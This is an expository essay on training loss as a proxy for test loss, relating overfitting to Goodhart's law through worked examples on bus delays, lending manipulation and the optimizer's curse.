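# Training loss as a proxy for test performance: overfitting, generalisation and Goodhart's law

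## Training loss, test loss and Goodhart's law

Training loss is a machine-learning model's average error on the examples its developers fitted it to. Test loss is its expected error on new examples from the same source. Developers want a low test loss, but they cannot compute it exactly because it depends on data that nobody has collected. They therefore lower the training loss as a proxy, a quantity that people optimise in place of the target they care about. According to Goodhart's law, a maxim from monetary economics, proxies tend to fail once people optimise them.

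### A small example

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict an output from an input using examples that contain both. Suppose a bus operator wants to predict how many minutes late a bus will arrive from the number of roadworks on its route. Half of all trips pass one set of roadworks and half pass three. Each set delays the bus by two minutes, and other traffic then shifts the arrival by −3, −1, +1 or +3 minutes with equal chance. This process is the data source, which the operator does not know. The operator has only a sample of *n* = 2 trips, in which a bus that passed one set arrived 3 minutes late and a bus that passed three arrived 7 minutes late.

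The operator's model multiplies the number of roadworks *x* by a slope *w*. A loss puts a number on each mistake, here the squared difference between predicted and actual lateness. For any model *f* and loss ℓ, the two averages are

$$\hat L_n(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i), \qquad L(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The first is training loss. The second is test loss, which is an expectation over the whole source. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use the statistical terms empirical risk and population risk. In the bus example, the training loss is 0.2 + 5(*w* − 2.4)² and the test loss is 5 + 5(*w* − 2)². The best slope is 2.4 for the sample and 2 for the source. They differ because both buses in the sample happened to meet slightly bad traffic.

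Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction that lowers training loss. Suppose it starts at *w* = 0 with a step size that halves the distance between *w* and 2.4 each time.

| Step | Slope *w* | Training loss | Test loss | Test minus training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.00 | 25.00 | −4.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 7.40 | 8.20 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 5.20 | 3.2 |
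| 3 | 2.1 | 0.65 | 5.05 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.31 | 5.31 | 5.0 |
| limit | 2.4 | 0.20 | 5.80 | 5.6 |

The last column is the generalisation gap, test loss minus training loss. Between steps 1 and 3 the gap grows more than fivefold while test loss falls from 8.20 to 5.05, so the gap can grow while the model improves. After step 3, training loss keeps falling but test loss rises. Only this second pattern, in which further fitting makes test loss worse, is overfitting. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defines overfitting in much the same way, as fitting the training data so closely that it becomes counterproductive.

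You can't tell from the size of the gap which pattern is under way. If both buses in the sample had instead met slightly good traffic and arrived 1 and 5 minutes late, gradient descent from zero would head for a slope of 1.6 and end with the same training loss (0.20), test loss (5.80) and gap (5.6) as before, but every step would lower test loss. In both cases, most of the gap arises because neither bus in the sample happened to meet one of the three-minute disturbances, and no choice of slope would remove that part.

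The operator can't see the source or the test-loss column, but it can keep some trips out of training and average the model's loss on them. This average is a test-set score, an estimate of test performance from a finite number of examples. If the operator chooses the model before looking at those trips, the estimate is right on average, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of trips. For a classifier that answers 90% of cases correctly, a test set of 10,000 examples gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

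### Three sources of excess loss

Even the best possible predictor of lateness has a test loss of 5, since nobody can foresee the other traffic. The interesting quantity is the excess above that floor, and learning theory splits it into three parts. Write *f*\* for the best predictor of any kind, *f*<sub>F</sub> for the one with the lowest test loss within the chosen class of models, *f*<sub>n</sub> for the one in that class with the lowest training loss, and *f̂* for the model that training actually delivers. Then

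$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(f_F)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(f_n)-L(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error is the extra loss that comes from restricting the class of models. It is zero for the bus model, because the class of slopes contains the true one, but would be 4 for a model that predicted the same lateness for every trip. Estimation error is the extra loss that comes from minimising the loss on a sample instead of on the source. Here it is 5.80 − 5 = 0.80. A richer class lowers approximation error and often raises estimation error.

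Optimisation error is the error left when training stops short of the exact minimum. According to *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet added this term to study learning when computation is limited. They argued that approximately minimising the loss over all the data can then work better than minimising it precisely over part of the data.

Approximation and estimation error are never negative, but optimisation error can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the same formula and incorrectly marks all three terms as never negative. If the operator stops at step 3, the optimisation error is 5.05 − 5.80 = −0.75, and the three terms sum to an excess of only 0.05. Stopping there cancels nearly all of the estimation error, which is why practitioners often stop training early on purpose.

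Jiao and colleagues avoid the difficulty by measuring optimisation error on the training loss, where it cannot be negative (at step 3 it is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45). The price is that their three terms no longer add up to the excess and only bound it from above. Let *S* be the largest difference, in either direction, between training and test loss anywhere in the class. Going from the test loss of the trained model to its training loss costs at most *S*. Its training loss exceeds that of *f*<sub>F</sub> by no more than the optimisation error, and going back from the training loss of *f*<sub>F</sub> to its test loss costs at most another *S*. Hence

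$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)\;\le\;\text{approximation error}+2S+\text{optimisation error on the training loss}.$$

Such a bound can be very loose. In the bus example, for slopes between 0 and 3, *S* is 8, so the bound for the exact minimiser is 16, while the true excess is 0.80.

### Goodhart's remark and Strathern's wording

Statisticians studied overfitting without needing Goodhart's law, which comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer inflation through monetary targets. Each bank chose the measure of the money supply whose past relationship with nominal incomes looked most stable, and tried to control it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed his law, that any "observed statistical regularity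 will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In his later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, restated Goodhart's law as the claim that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. A year later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), which discusses the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

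On either wording, a measure may lose its value as a guide while its target improves, stalls or declines. Writers on AI have mostly cared about the last two cases. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a metric used so heavily that more optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) separates the three outcomes. The effect is benign if the target keeps improving although the proxy becomes a worse guide to it, weak if the target stops improving short of its best value, and strong if the target gets worse. The paper's formal definition of the strong effect is stricter and requires the target to fall to its lowest possible value. The looser sense suits training runs better, because a squared error cannot go below zero, which limits how far training can reduce it.

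Optimisation pressure is how far a search or a training run takes the proxy beyond its typical value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make this precise with a thought experiment in which someone draws many candidate models at random, ranks them by the proxy and keeps the top fraction α. A smaller α means more pressure. In their supervised-learning case, the proxy is negative training loss and the goal is negative test loss.

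In the bus example, the effect of optimising training loss depends on the method as well as on how hard we optimise. Suppose we draw slopes at random between 0 and 4 and keep those with the lowest training loss on the original sample. The average test loss is 11.7 with no selection, 7.5 for the best half and 5.9 for the best tenth. It approaches 5.8 as the selection becomes extreme, without ever rising. Among the last few slopes left, training loss has almost no correlation with test loss, and the average test loss stays above the attainable 5, so there is a Goodhart effect, but a weak one. Gradient descent from zero, using the same two trips and the same loss, reached a better slope and then moved on to a worse one.

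### What stands in for what

So far we have considered only one substitution, using a sample in place of the distribution it was drawn from. In practice, model developers make two more, and an argument about one of the three often does not apply to the others.

Of these substitutions, using the sample in place of the source is the mildest in one respect, because more data fixes the problem. As the operator records more trips, the slope that minimises training loss converges to 2. Theorists use the word "proxy" for this relation. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018), for example, introduces training loss as a "sample-average proxy for the population risk". Overfitting in the strict sense is a failure of this substitution. Researchers dispute whether it is also a case of Goodhart's law. In some settings, a model can fit its sample perfectly, including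 the noise, with little increase in test loss.

A second substitution concerns the loss itself. Someone who builds an image classifier usually wants accuracy, the share of correct answers. But accuracy works poorly with gradient descent, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no answers and so doesn't show how to improve the model. The builder therefore trains on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. One example is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model can have a lower cross-entropy than another and still be less accurate. For example, on three yes-or-no questions, a model that gives probability 0.51 to the right answer each time gets all three right, with an average cross-entropy of 0.67. A model that gives 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40 gets one wrong, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.31. With unlimited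 data and a class of models rich enough to contain the true probabilities, the model with the lowest cross-entropy also has the best accuracy. With a poorer class, the model with the lowest cross-entropy may not be the most accurate, however much data there is.

A proxy is misspecified if it would differ from its target even with unlimited data. The cause can be the records rather than the formula. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer of which entries in a medical record best predict a stroke. Some of the strongest predictors made no medical sense, including accidental injury and a benign breast lump. The researchers had no direct record of strokes, so they used billing codes, which exist only for people who went to a doctor and got a diagnosis. The model had largely learned to identify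 people who use health care a lot, and more records of the same kind would not have changed that.

The remaining substitution puts the test distribution in place of the conditions in which people use the model. Test loss is an average over data from a particular source, and conditions of use may differ from that source, which is called distribution shift. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that recognises insects by the foliage behind them and fails when the background changes. Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (2023), which Goodhart himself wrote with Hennessy, studies a statistician who fits a scoring formula to honest data and then publishes it. If the formula gives weight β to some input, and shifting that input by an amount *a* costs a person *ca*²/2, then the person's best move is to shift it by β/*c*. This raises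 the score by β²/*c* without changing the true outcome. This case is much closer to the one Goodhart had in mind in 1975, because people respond to the measure.

A held-out test set catches some of these problems better than others. It exposes a model that has learned the peculiarities of its training sample, but it exposes a bad surrogate only if someone scores the model by the metric they really want, with labels they can trust. It cannot detect a shift that begins after release. El-Mhamdi and Hoang object to testing on fixed datasets for this reason, giving the example of recommendation systems that change their users' tastes.

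"Test performance" can mean test loss or the metric we care about, measured on data from the same source. Neither is the same as success in use. For each, we can follow the successive models in a training run and ask whether test performance keeps improving, levels off or gets worse as training loss falls.

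## Arguments over whether overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law

In 2019, a reader of *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth's essay on modelling the law formally, asked why anyone needed a new model. The reader wrote that developers minimise training error when they care about test error, which seemed a clear example of Goodhart's law. In the reader's example, a network with far more parameters than data points would reach nearly zero training error but most likely fail badly on unseen data.

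Goodhart's law is about measures that become targets, and training loss is a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) makes this point from the standard textbook definition of training a deep network as minimising a cost. When a model overfits, training loss also stops being a good measure of test performance, which is the kind of failure the law describes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also write that overfitting "can be regarded as an instance of Goodhart's law".

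Some machine-learning researchers draw a closer parallel between overfitting and Goodhart's law. In their account, someone who trains an image classifier on cross-entropy is optimising a proxy objective on a proxy dataset. The target improves with the proxy at first because the two are similar, but once training has fully exploited that similarity, only the proxy improves. This describes many training runs well, but it doesn't separate two faults that have different remedies. If accuracy on new images starts to fall, the cause could be the training sample or the use of cross-entropy, and more data would fix only a problem with the sample.

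The same researchers sometimes propose a stronger law, that effective optimisation of any proxy eventually leaves the target much worse than if nobody had optimised at all. The bus example is a counterexample, since training to the limit lowers test loss from 25 to 5.80. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that maximising a proxy that correlates with a target may still lead to the wrong choice, but denies that stronger optimisation always hurts the target. Supporters of the stronger law also recommend much larger models as one cure for overfitting. A larger model can usually lower training loss further, so if the cure works, more effective optimisation of the proxy does not always do harm.

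The reader's prediction about large networks was also too strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang report that deep networks usually perform best when they are heavily oversized and fit their training data perfectly. This finding doesn't settle whether overfitting, when it happens, is a case of Goodhart's law.

### The nail factory

Wentworth's essay took up a question from Scott Garrabrant, who wanted a model in which optimising something close to what you want gives worse results than not optimising at all. Adding noise to the target usually isn't enough. If the noise is unrelated to the target and roughly constant in size, the highest value of the proxy will tend to be a point where both the noise and the target are high, so you should still push the proxy as far as you can. (Heavy-tailed noise can be an exception.)

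Wentworth used the old story of a Soviet nail factory that officials judged by the number of nails it made, so it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. He drew a causal graph with arrows from the factory's decisions to their effects, in which the value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding a machine affects value only through the number of nails, so the nail count is a safe guide to how many machines to buy. It is a bad guide to the choice of mould, because a smaller mould gives more nails but also makes them smaller. In general, a proxy is safe if every path from the decision to the thing you want passes through it. Otherwise, the optimiser can improve the proxy while making whatever lies on the other paths worse.

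This makes harm possible but not certain. If the factory starts with a random mould that makes giant, useless nails, a smaller mould improves both the number of nails and their size. Wentworth answered that real organisations rarely start from random points. People usually agree at once to any change that improves one thing and harms nothing, so the factory is already at a Pareto optimum, where improving one quantity makes another worse. Raising the nail count from there must make something else worse, though total value may still rise for a while if the factory was making too few nails.

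Another reader and Wentworth arrived at a shorter version in the comments. Suppose we want *x* + *y* to be large but can only see *x*, and the possible points satisfy *x*² + *y*² ≤ 2. Start at *x* = 0, *y* = 1. Raising *x* while *y* stays at 1 increases the sum from 1 to 2, its maximum, at the edge point (1, 1). To raise *x* further, we have to move along the circle, which lowers *y*. When *x* reaches its maximum of about 1.41, *y* has fallen to 0 and the sum to about 1.41.

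Wentworth replied to the comment that overfitting does fit his causal-graph model. In the bus example, the slope affects the predictions for all trips, but only the two sampled trips enter the training loss, so there is a path from the slope to test loss that bypasses the proxy. The reader had also assumed that training starts near a Pareto optimum, and Wentworth asked what the competing objectives were supposed to be. The reader answered that they were training error and test error, and that developers can observe only one of them before deployment.

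This answer is half right. For slopes below 2 or above 2.4, the operator can lower both losses at once. Between 2 and 2.4, any change that lowers one loss raises the other, so these slopes are the Pareto optima, and overfitting is movement along them towards lower training loss and higher test loss. But gradient descent started at 0, far from these slopes. Most of its progress lowered both losses, and the end result was far better than no training, so by Garrabrant's standard there was no Goodhart effect.

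But training can make a model worse overall if the model is already good to begin with. Suppose the operator has learned a slope of 2 from years of records and then continues training on the two trips alone. Test loss rises from 5.00 to 5.80. The reader's argument therefore fits fine-tuning better than training from scratch, because in fine-tuning developers continue to train a working model on a small new dataset.

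### Which of the four variants apply

In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants by what causes the collapse.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for favourable noise. This applies to every training run on a finite sample, since a model's training loss always depends partly on which examples were sampled. But regressional Goodhart on its own explains the generalisation gap better than it explains overfitting. In the simple version, with normally distributed noise, candidates with a higher proxy still have a higher goal on average, though not as high as the proxy suggests.

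The extremal variant, in which a relationship that held among ordinary cases fails among extreme ones, is a closer match. If we draw slopes evenly between 0 and 4, training loss and test loss have a correlation of 0.79, so an operator who compared a few random slopes would have good reason to trust training loss. But the correlation is −0.88 for slopes drawn between 2 and 2.4, where gradient descent takes its last steps.

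It is odd, then, that Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate extremal Goodhart in machine learning with underfitting, the opposite of overfitting. In their example, someone approximates a relationship with a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed data. Selecting cases with that approximation then leads to a region where those terms matter.

The puzzle disappears because the paper's example uses the fitted model's output as a proxy to choose among states of the world, whereas ordinary training uses the training loss as a proxy to choose among models. The bus operator would face the problem in the paper's example if it searched thousands of possible routes for the one with the lowest predicted lateness. That search could be misled by a formula that was too simple or one that had fitted noise. Developers run the same risk when they train a model to score highly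 on a learned reward model. The paper's conclusion names limited data alongside overly simple models as a source of extremal effects, so it leaves room for overfitting too.

Causal Goodhart happens when optimising changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Fitting a model to a fixed sample has no such effect. A slope of 2.25 has a test loss of 5.31 whether gradient descent found it or somebody guessed it. Likewise, picking one of several algorithms because it did well on some test inputs does not change how well it will do on others.

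The adversarial variant needs another agent with goals of its own. A sample of bus trips contains no such agent, but a sample that came from people could. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the possibility that an attacker plants data designed to widen the gap between measure and goal. Hennessy and Goodhart mention a subtler case from earlier work by Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler, in which a statistician wants only to predict what a person would most prefer. That person may still have reason to misreport, because the fitting method drops some inputs, and a report about an input matters only if the method keeps that input. In both cases, though, the response comes before training, so more training on the fixed sample does not provoke more of it.

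Regressional and extremal Goodhart can apply to training on a fixed sample, but causal and adversarial Goodhart do not. This supports the claim that overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law only if one accepts all four variants as versions of it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

### People respond and samples do not

The main objection to the claim is that training data do not adapt, whereas the people in Goodhart's original cases could. The relationships that central banks relied on in the 1970s came from the behaviour of banks, firms and households, who could act differently when the policy changed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that Goodhart's remark is close to a critique the economist Robert Lucas made at about the same time, that a model estimated under one policy may fail under another because people adjust. By contrast, the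 two trips in the bus operator's sample stay the same however long gradient descent runs.

Hennessy and Goodhart formalise this mechanism in a model where people shift their inputs after a statistician publishes a formula fitted to honest data. The statistician uses ridge regression, which minimises squared error on the sample while keeping the sum of the squared slopes below some limit *t*. Statisticians impose such limits to reduce overfitting. The limit pulls the slopes towards zero, which introduces some bias but makes them depend less on chance features of the sample.

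Suppose a lender scores applicants on two inputs with fitted slopes of 0.6 and 0.8, so that *t* = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If shifting an input by *a* again costs *ca*²/2, with *c* = 2, an applicant's best shifts are 0.3 and 0.4. Together they raise the score by 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is *t*/*c*, and they cost each applicant 0.25. The applicants are no better as borrowers than before. Write *e* for the difference between the score an honest applicant would get and the true expected outcome. The mean squared error of the lender's predictions is then

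$$\mathbb{E}[e^2]+2\,\frac{t}{c}\,\mathbb{E}[e]+\left(\frac{t}{c}\right)^2 .$$

If the formula was right on average for honest applicants, the middle term is zero and manipulation adds 0.25 to the error.

In this expression, overfitting raises E[*e*²], and manipulation accounts for the terms that contain *t*/*c*. With unlimited honest data, the lender would learn the true slopes and overfitting would disappear, but applicants would still shift their inputs. If manipulation became impossibly expensive, *t*/*c* would go to zero and any overfitting would remain. The amount of manipulation does not depend directly on how hard the lender worked to lower training loss. A lender who had guessed the slopes 0.6 and 0.8 would face the same shifts. In this model, the pressure that makes the prediction fail comes from the applicants, and Hennessy and Goodhart treat overfitting and "Goodhart bias" as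 separate problems.

I would not call this decisive, because Goodhart's sentence of 1975 does not mention a mechanism.

Goodhart's wording covers any "observed statistical regularity", which includes a correlation of 0.79 between training loss and test loss across slopes. That correlation collapses once someone uses training loss to choose the slope. The wording therefore supports a broad reading of the law that includes overfitting, although the historical cases support a narrower one.

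### Whether the cures carry over

Wentworth had a more practical reason for distinguishing overfitting from Goodhart's law. In the comments to *Constructing Goodhart*, he wrote that most of the usual solutions to overfitting do not generalise to Goodhart problems in fields such as management. If he is right, describing a management problem as overfitting does little to help a manager solve it.

Others think that several cures for overfitting also help with problems with proxies elsewhere, and that this makes the comparison useful. Developers penalise large parameters, and a government could similarly put a small charge on every email or make court fees rise steeply with the number of lawsuits a company files. Just as developers add random noise during training, a teacher could hold quizzes at random times so that students study instead of cramming. An exchange could suspend trading when prices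 become too volatile, much as developers stop training early.

We can test some of these in the lending model. Penalties used against overfitting also reduce manipulation. If the lender tightens the limit so that both slopes halve, the inflation of scores falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The penalty reduces overfitting by making the slopes less sensitive to the sample, but it reduces manipulation by making cheating less worthwhile. A lender with plenty of data who tuned the penalty only to prevent overfitting would therefore use almost no penalty, even though applicants would have as much reason to cheat as ever. Hennessy and Goodhart also show that a planner who counted the applicants' costs would choose a heavier penalty than the statistician does.

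Averaging several models is another standard way to make predictions less dependent on one sample, and it helps too. If one model puts a slope of 1 on the first input only and another puts a slope of 1 on the second only, applicants spend 0.25 under either model. The average has a slope of 0.5 on each input, and applicants spend 0.125 under it.

The lender has a better remedy that has no counterpart in overfitting. Since every applicant inflates their score by the same 0.5, the lender can subtract 0.5 from all scores and predict as well as it did on honest data. Applicants keep spending 0.25 each with no net gain, because anyone who stopped would save 0.25 but lose 0.5 in score. If the cost of cheating depends on the percentage change in an input, as it might with company accounts, the lender has to lower the slopes instead. Hennessy and Goodhart's general procedure covers both cases. For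 each candidate formula, the statistician alters the training inputs as people would if they faced that formula, then measures the fit. This requires knowing the cost of manipulation, which a real lender may not know.

In the abstract they deposited with the London Business School, Hennessy and Goodhart state that standard cross-validation, a check for overfitting, fails to detect Goodhart bias. In cross-validation, a statistician repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. Nobody had an incentive to cheat when the historical data was collected, so the held-out part is as free of manipulation as the part used for fitting. Early stopping in its usual form does not work against Goodhart bias either, since it relies on held-out data to show when to stop.

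A factory owner could try something similar by having inspectors judge how useful a random sample of nails really is. But this would measure the goal directly, and an owner who could afford to do it routinely would have little need to count nails. Workers would also start to prepare for the inspections if their pay depended on them.

Of the remedies for overfitting, making the optimiser more powerful transfers least well to institutions. A very large network can sometimes fit its training data without doing worse on new data, but a nail factory that gets better at raising its nail count will make smaller nails unless it also finds a way to make more good ones. Even people who favour the comparison between overfitting and Goodhart's law advise against trying this remedy on institutions.

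Wentworth was therefore right about the cures that depend on held-out data, the ones developers rely on most, but too pessimistic about penalties and averaging.

### Whether developers can tell a harmless gap from a harmful one

Maier and colleagues link overfitting to Goodhart's law because they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. Estimation error, they write, "can be seen as a second source of misspecification", because a finite dataset defines the objective on only some of the possible inputs. They apply the same reasoning to the gap between a developer's intent and the formal objective as to the gap between that objective on a sample and on the whole source. They argue that without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can distinguish them from gaps that lead to Goodhart failure under strong optimisation, or locate the breaking point in advance.

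They argue that, with either estimation error or misspecification, a developer cannot know beforehand whether further optimisation will do harm, because the true goal has no mathematical expression and so nobody can study how far the proxy departs from it. They do not quite say that the two problems look alike.

That reason holds for a developer's intentions but not for test loss, which has an exact definition and which anyone with spare data can estimate. Suppose the bus operator has kept 1,000 trips out of training. The expected loss on those trips is 0.75 higher for the final slope of 2.4 than for the slope of 2.1 at step 3, and the standard error of that difference is only about 0.10, so the operator will almost certainly see that training went too far. The operator may not see this until training has passed the best point, so Maier and colleagues are right that held-out data does not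 locate the point in advance. But the operator can save a copy of the model at each step and go back to the best one. Their argument therefore also needs the premise that the harm is irreversible. They supply that premise for AI systems that escape human control, but it does not apply to a model that predicts bus delays badly in a test.

Good results on held-out data are falsely reassuring when the target is misspecified. In the stroke study, held-out records would also have contained billing codes, so a model that got better at identifying people who often see doctors would have improved on both the training and held-out data.

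Some of what Maier and colleagues call estimation error belongs with misspecification. They point out that real datasets are often biased as well as finite. If the operator recorded only weekday trips, neither keeping some of them out of training nor recording a million more weekdays would reveal anything about weekends. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks that never change.

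### What each definition implies

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* describes someone who sees a relationship between two variables and changes one, expecting the other to change accordingly. It defines a Goodhart failure as a case where the result falls short of that expectation and the person sees that they should have acted differently.

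| What makes something a case of Goodhart's law | Is overfitting on a fixed sample a case? |
|---|---|
| People change their behaviour in response to the measure, as in the monetary cases and in Hennessy and Goodhart | No |
| A measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Strathern) | Yes, and so is a large generalisation gap while test loss is still falling |
| Optimisation makes the relationship between goal and proxy collapse (Manheim and Garrabrant) | Yes, through the regressional and extremal variants |
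| Goal and proxy have zero or negative correlation among the top-scoring candidates (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) | It depends on which models count as candidates |
| The target disappoints someone who extrapolated from past data (*Goodhart Typology*) | Yes, if they trained past the best point because they expected test loss to keep falling |
| The result is worse than no optimisation at all (*Constructing Goodhart*) | Rarely when training starts from scratch, more easily when it starts from a good model |

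El-Mhamdi and Hoang call overfitting a case of Goodhart's law, but they say it is not yet clear how their analysis could predict it, because they do not know which probability distribution describes the models that training is likely to produce. In the bus example, the sign of the correlation depends on that distribution. Among slopes drawn at random from 0 to 4, the correlation in the top-scoring group shrinks towards zero but stays positive, while it is negative among the slopes that gradient descent visits after passing 2.

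How often overfitting happens and how much it harms test performance depend on the case, not on how we define the terms. In the bus example, they depended on the traffic that two buses happened to meet. For a large network, they depend on how noisy the data is, how many examples there are, and which of the many models that fit them the training method finds. Many large networks do not fail on unseen data, although there was a reasonable argument that they would.

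## Why the chosen model's training score is too good

A model's training loss is an unbiased estimate of its test loss (right on average) if the model is picked before anyone sees the sample. When somebody tries many models and keeps the one with the lowest training loss, that loss is on average lower than the model's test loss. This is regressional Goodhart, because the choice favours models that happen to suit the sample as well as models that are good.

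### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the recommended option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The proof takes two lines. Let *v*<sub>i</sub> be the true value of option *i* and *V*<sub>i</sub> an unbiased estimate of it. Let *a* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the option with the highest true value. Then

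$$V_a-v_a\;\ge\;V_a-v_b\;\ge\;V_b-v_b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[V_a-v_a]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[V_b-v_b]=0.$$

The first inequality holds because *b* is truly at least as good as *a*, and the second because *a* has the higher estimate. The last average is zero because *b* does not depend on the estimates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in this form, which does not require the errors to be independent or normally distributed. The average disappointment is zero only if the truly best option always has the highest estimate.

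With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54. This overestimate, or disappointment, shrinks when the options differ in value, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction gives new figures for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, yet the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed. The old figures match the average of *V*<sub>a</sub> − *v*<sub>b</sub>, the middle term in the proof. This is the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's true value, so it leaves out the value lost by picking the wrong option.

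### A thousand classifiers that guess

Suppose a developer scores 1,000 classifiers on 100 yes-or-no items, and every classifier guesses at random. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The chance that a given classifier gets 66 or more items right is only about 0.09%. But the chance that all 1,000 get fewer than 66 right is about 0.9991<sup>1000</sup>, or 41%, so at least one reaches 66 about 59% of the time. The best of the 1,000 scores is about 66% on average.

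| Classifiers tried | Average best score, 100 items | Average best score, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 66.1% | 51.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 73.8% | 52.4% |

On 100 new items, the winner would average 50%, like any other classifier in the group. Trying more classifiers makes the winning score more misleading but does not make the winner worse. The number of items matters much more than the number of classifiers. Using a hundred times as many items cuts the bias to a tenth, while going from 1,000 classifiers to a million raises it by only about half.

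These figures assume that the classifiers guess independently. Smith and Winkler point out that positive correlation between the errors reduces the disappointment. If the 1,000 classifiers were a hundred copies each of ten independent guessers, the best score would average 57.7%. In training, a model usually gives almost the same predictions after one step of gradient descent as before it, so a run of a million steps offers far less choice than a million independent guessers.

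Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose the true accuracies do vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. Then about half the variance in scores on 100 items comes from real differences and half from luck, so the best estimate of a classifier's accuracy is halfway between its score and 50%. The highest scorer of 1,000 classifiers would score about 73% on average and have a true accuracy of about 61%.

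Ben-Haim asks where an analyst is supposed to get these prior probabilities. When there are many candidates, the analyst can estimate them partly from the scores. The scores of the 1,000 guessers have a spread of 5 points, which is what chance alone would produce, so a developer could infer that there was little or no real difference between the guessers. Statisticians call this hierarchical Bayesian analysis, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's method is of this kind.

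### From choosing a model to fitting one

Fitting a model also involves choosing one, but from infinitely many candidates. The bus operator can pick any slope, and for each fixed slope the training loss equals the test loss on average. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, apply the same reasoning to this case. The average of a minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the averages, so the expected training loss of the best-fitting model is at most the lowest test loss among the candidates. The fitted model's test loss is at least that lowest value, so on average it is at least as high as the training loss.

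Counting candidates no longer helps to find the size of the gap, since there are infinitely many. For squared error, however, there is an exact formula. Treat the inputs as fixed, and suppose each label *y*<sub>i</sub> is a true value plus independent noise. Let *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> be the fitted model's prediction for that input, and let *y*′<sub>i</sub> be a fresh label for the same input, with new noise. Expanding the two squares gives

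$$\mathbb{E}(y'_i-\hat y_i)^2-\mathbb{E}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=2\,\mathbb{E}[y_i\hat y_i]-2\,\mathbb{E}[y'_i\hat y_i],$$

because the terms in *ŷ*<sub>i</sub>² cancel, and *y*<sub>i</sub>² and *y*′<sub>i</sub>² have the same average. The fresh label is independent of the fit and has the same mean as the old one, so E[*y*′<sub>i</sub>*ŷ*<sub>i</sub>] = E[*y*<sub>i</sub>]E[*ŷ*<sub>i</sub>]. The right-hand side is therefore twice the covariance between the label and its own fitted value. Averaging over the *n* examples gives

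$$\text{expected gap}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i).$$

Statisticians call this expected gap the optimism of the training error. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) describes the covariances as "self-influence terms" because each measures how strongly the noise in a label pulls the model's prediction towards that label. The derivation does not assume that the model is linear or correct. In *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986), Efron proved a version that also covers other losses, including the share of wrong answers.

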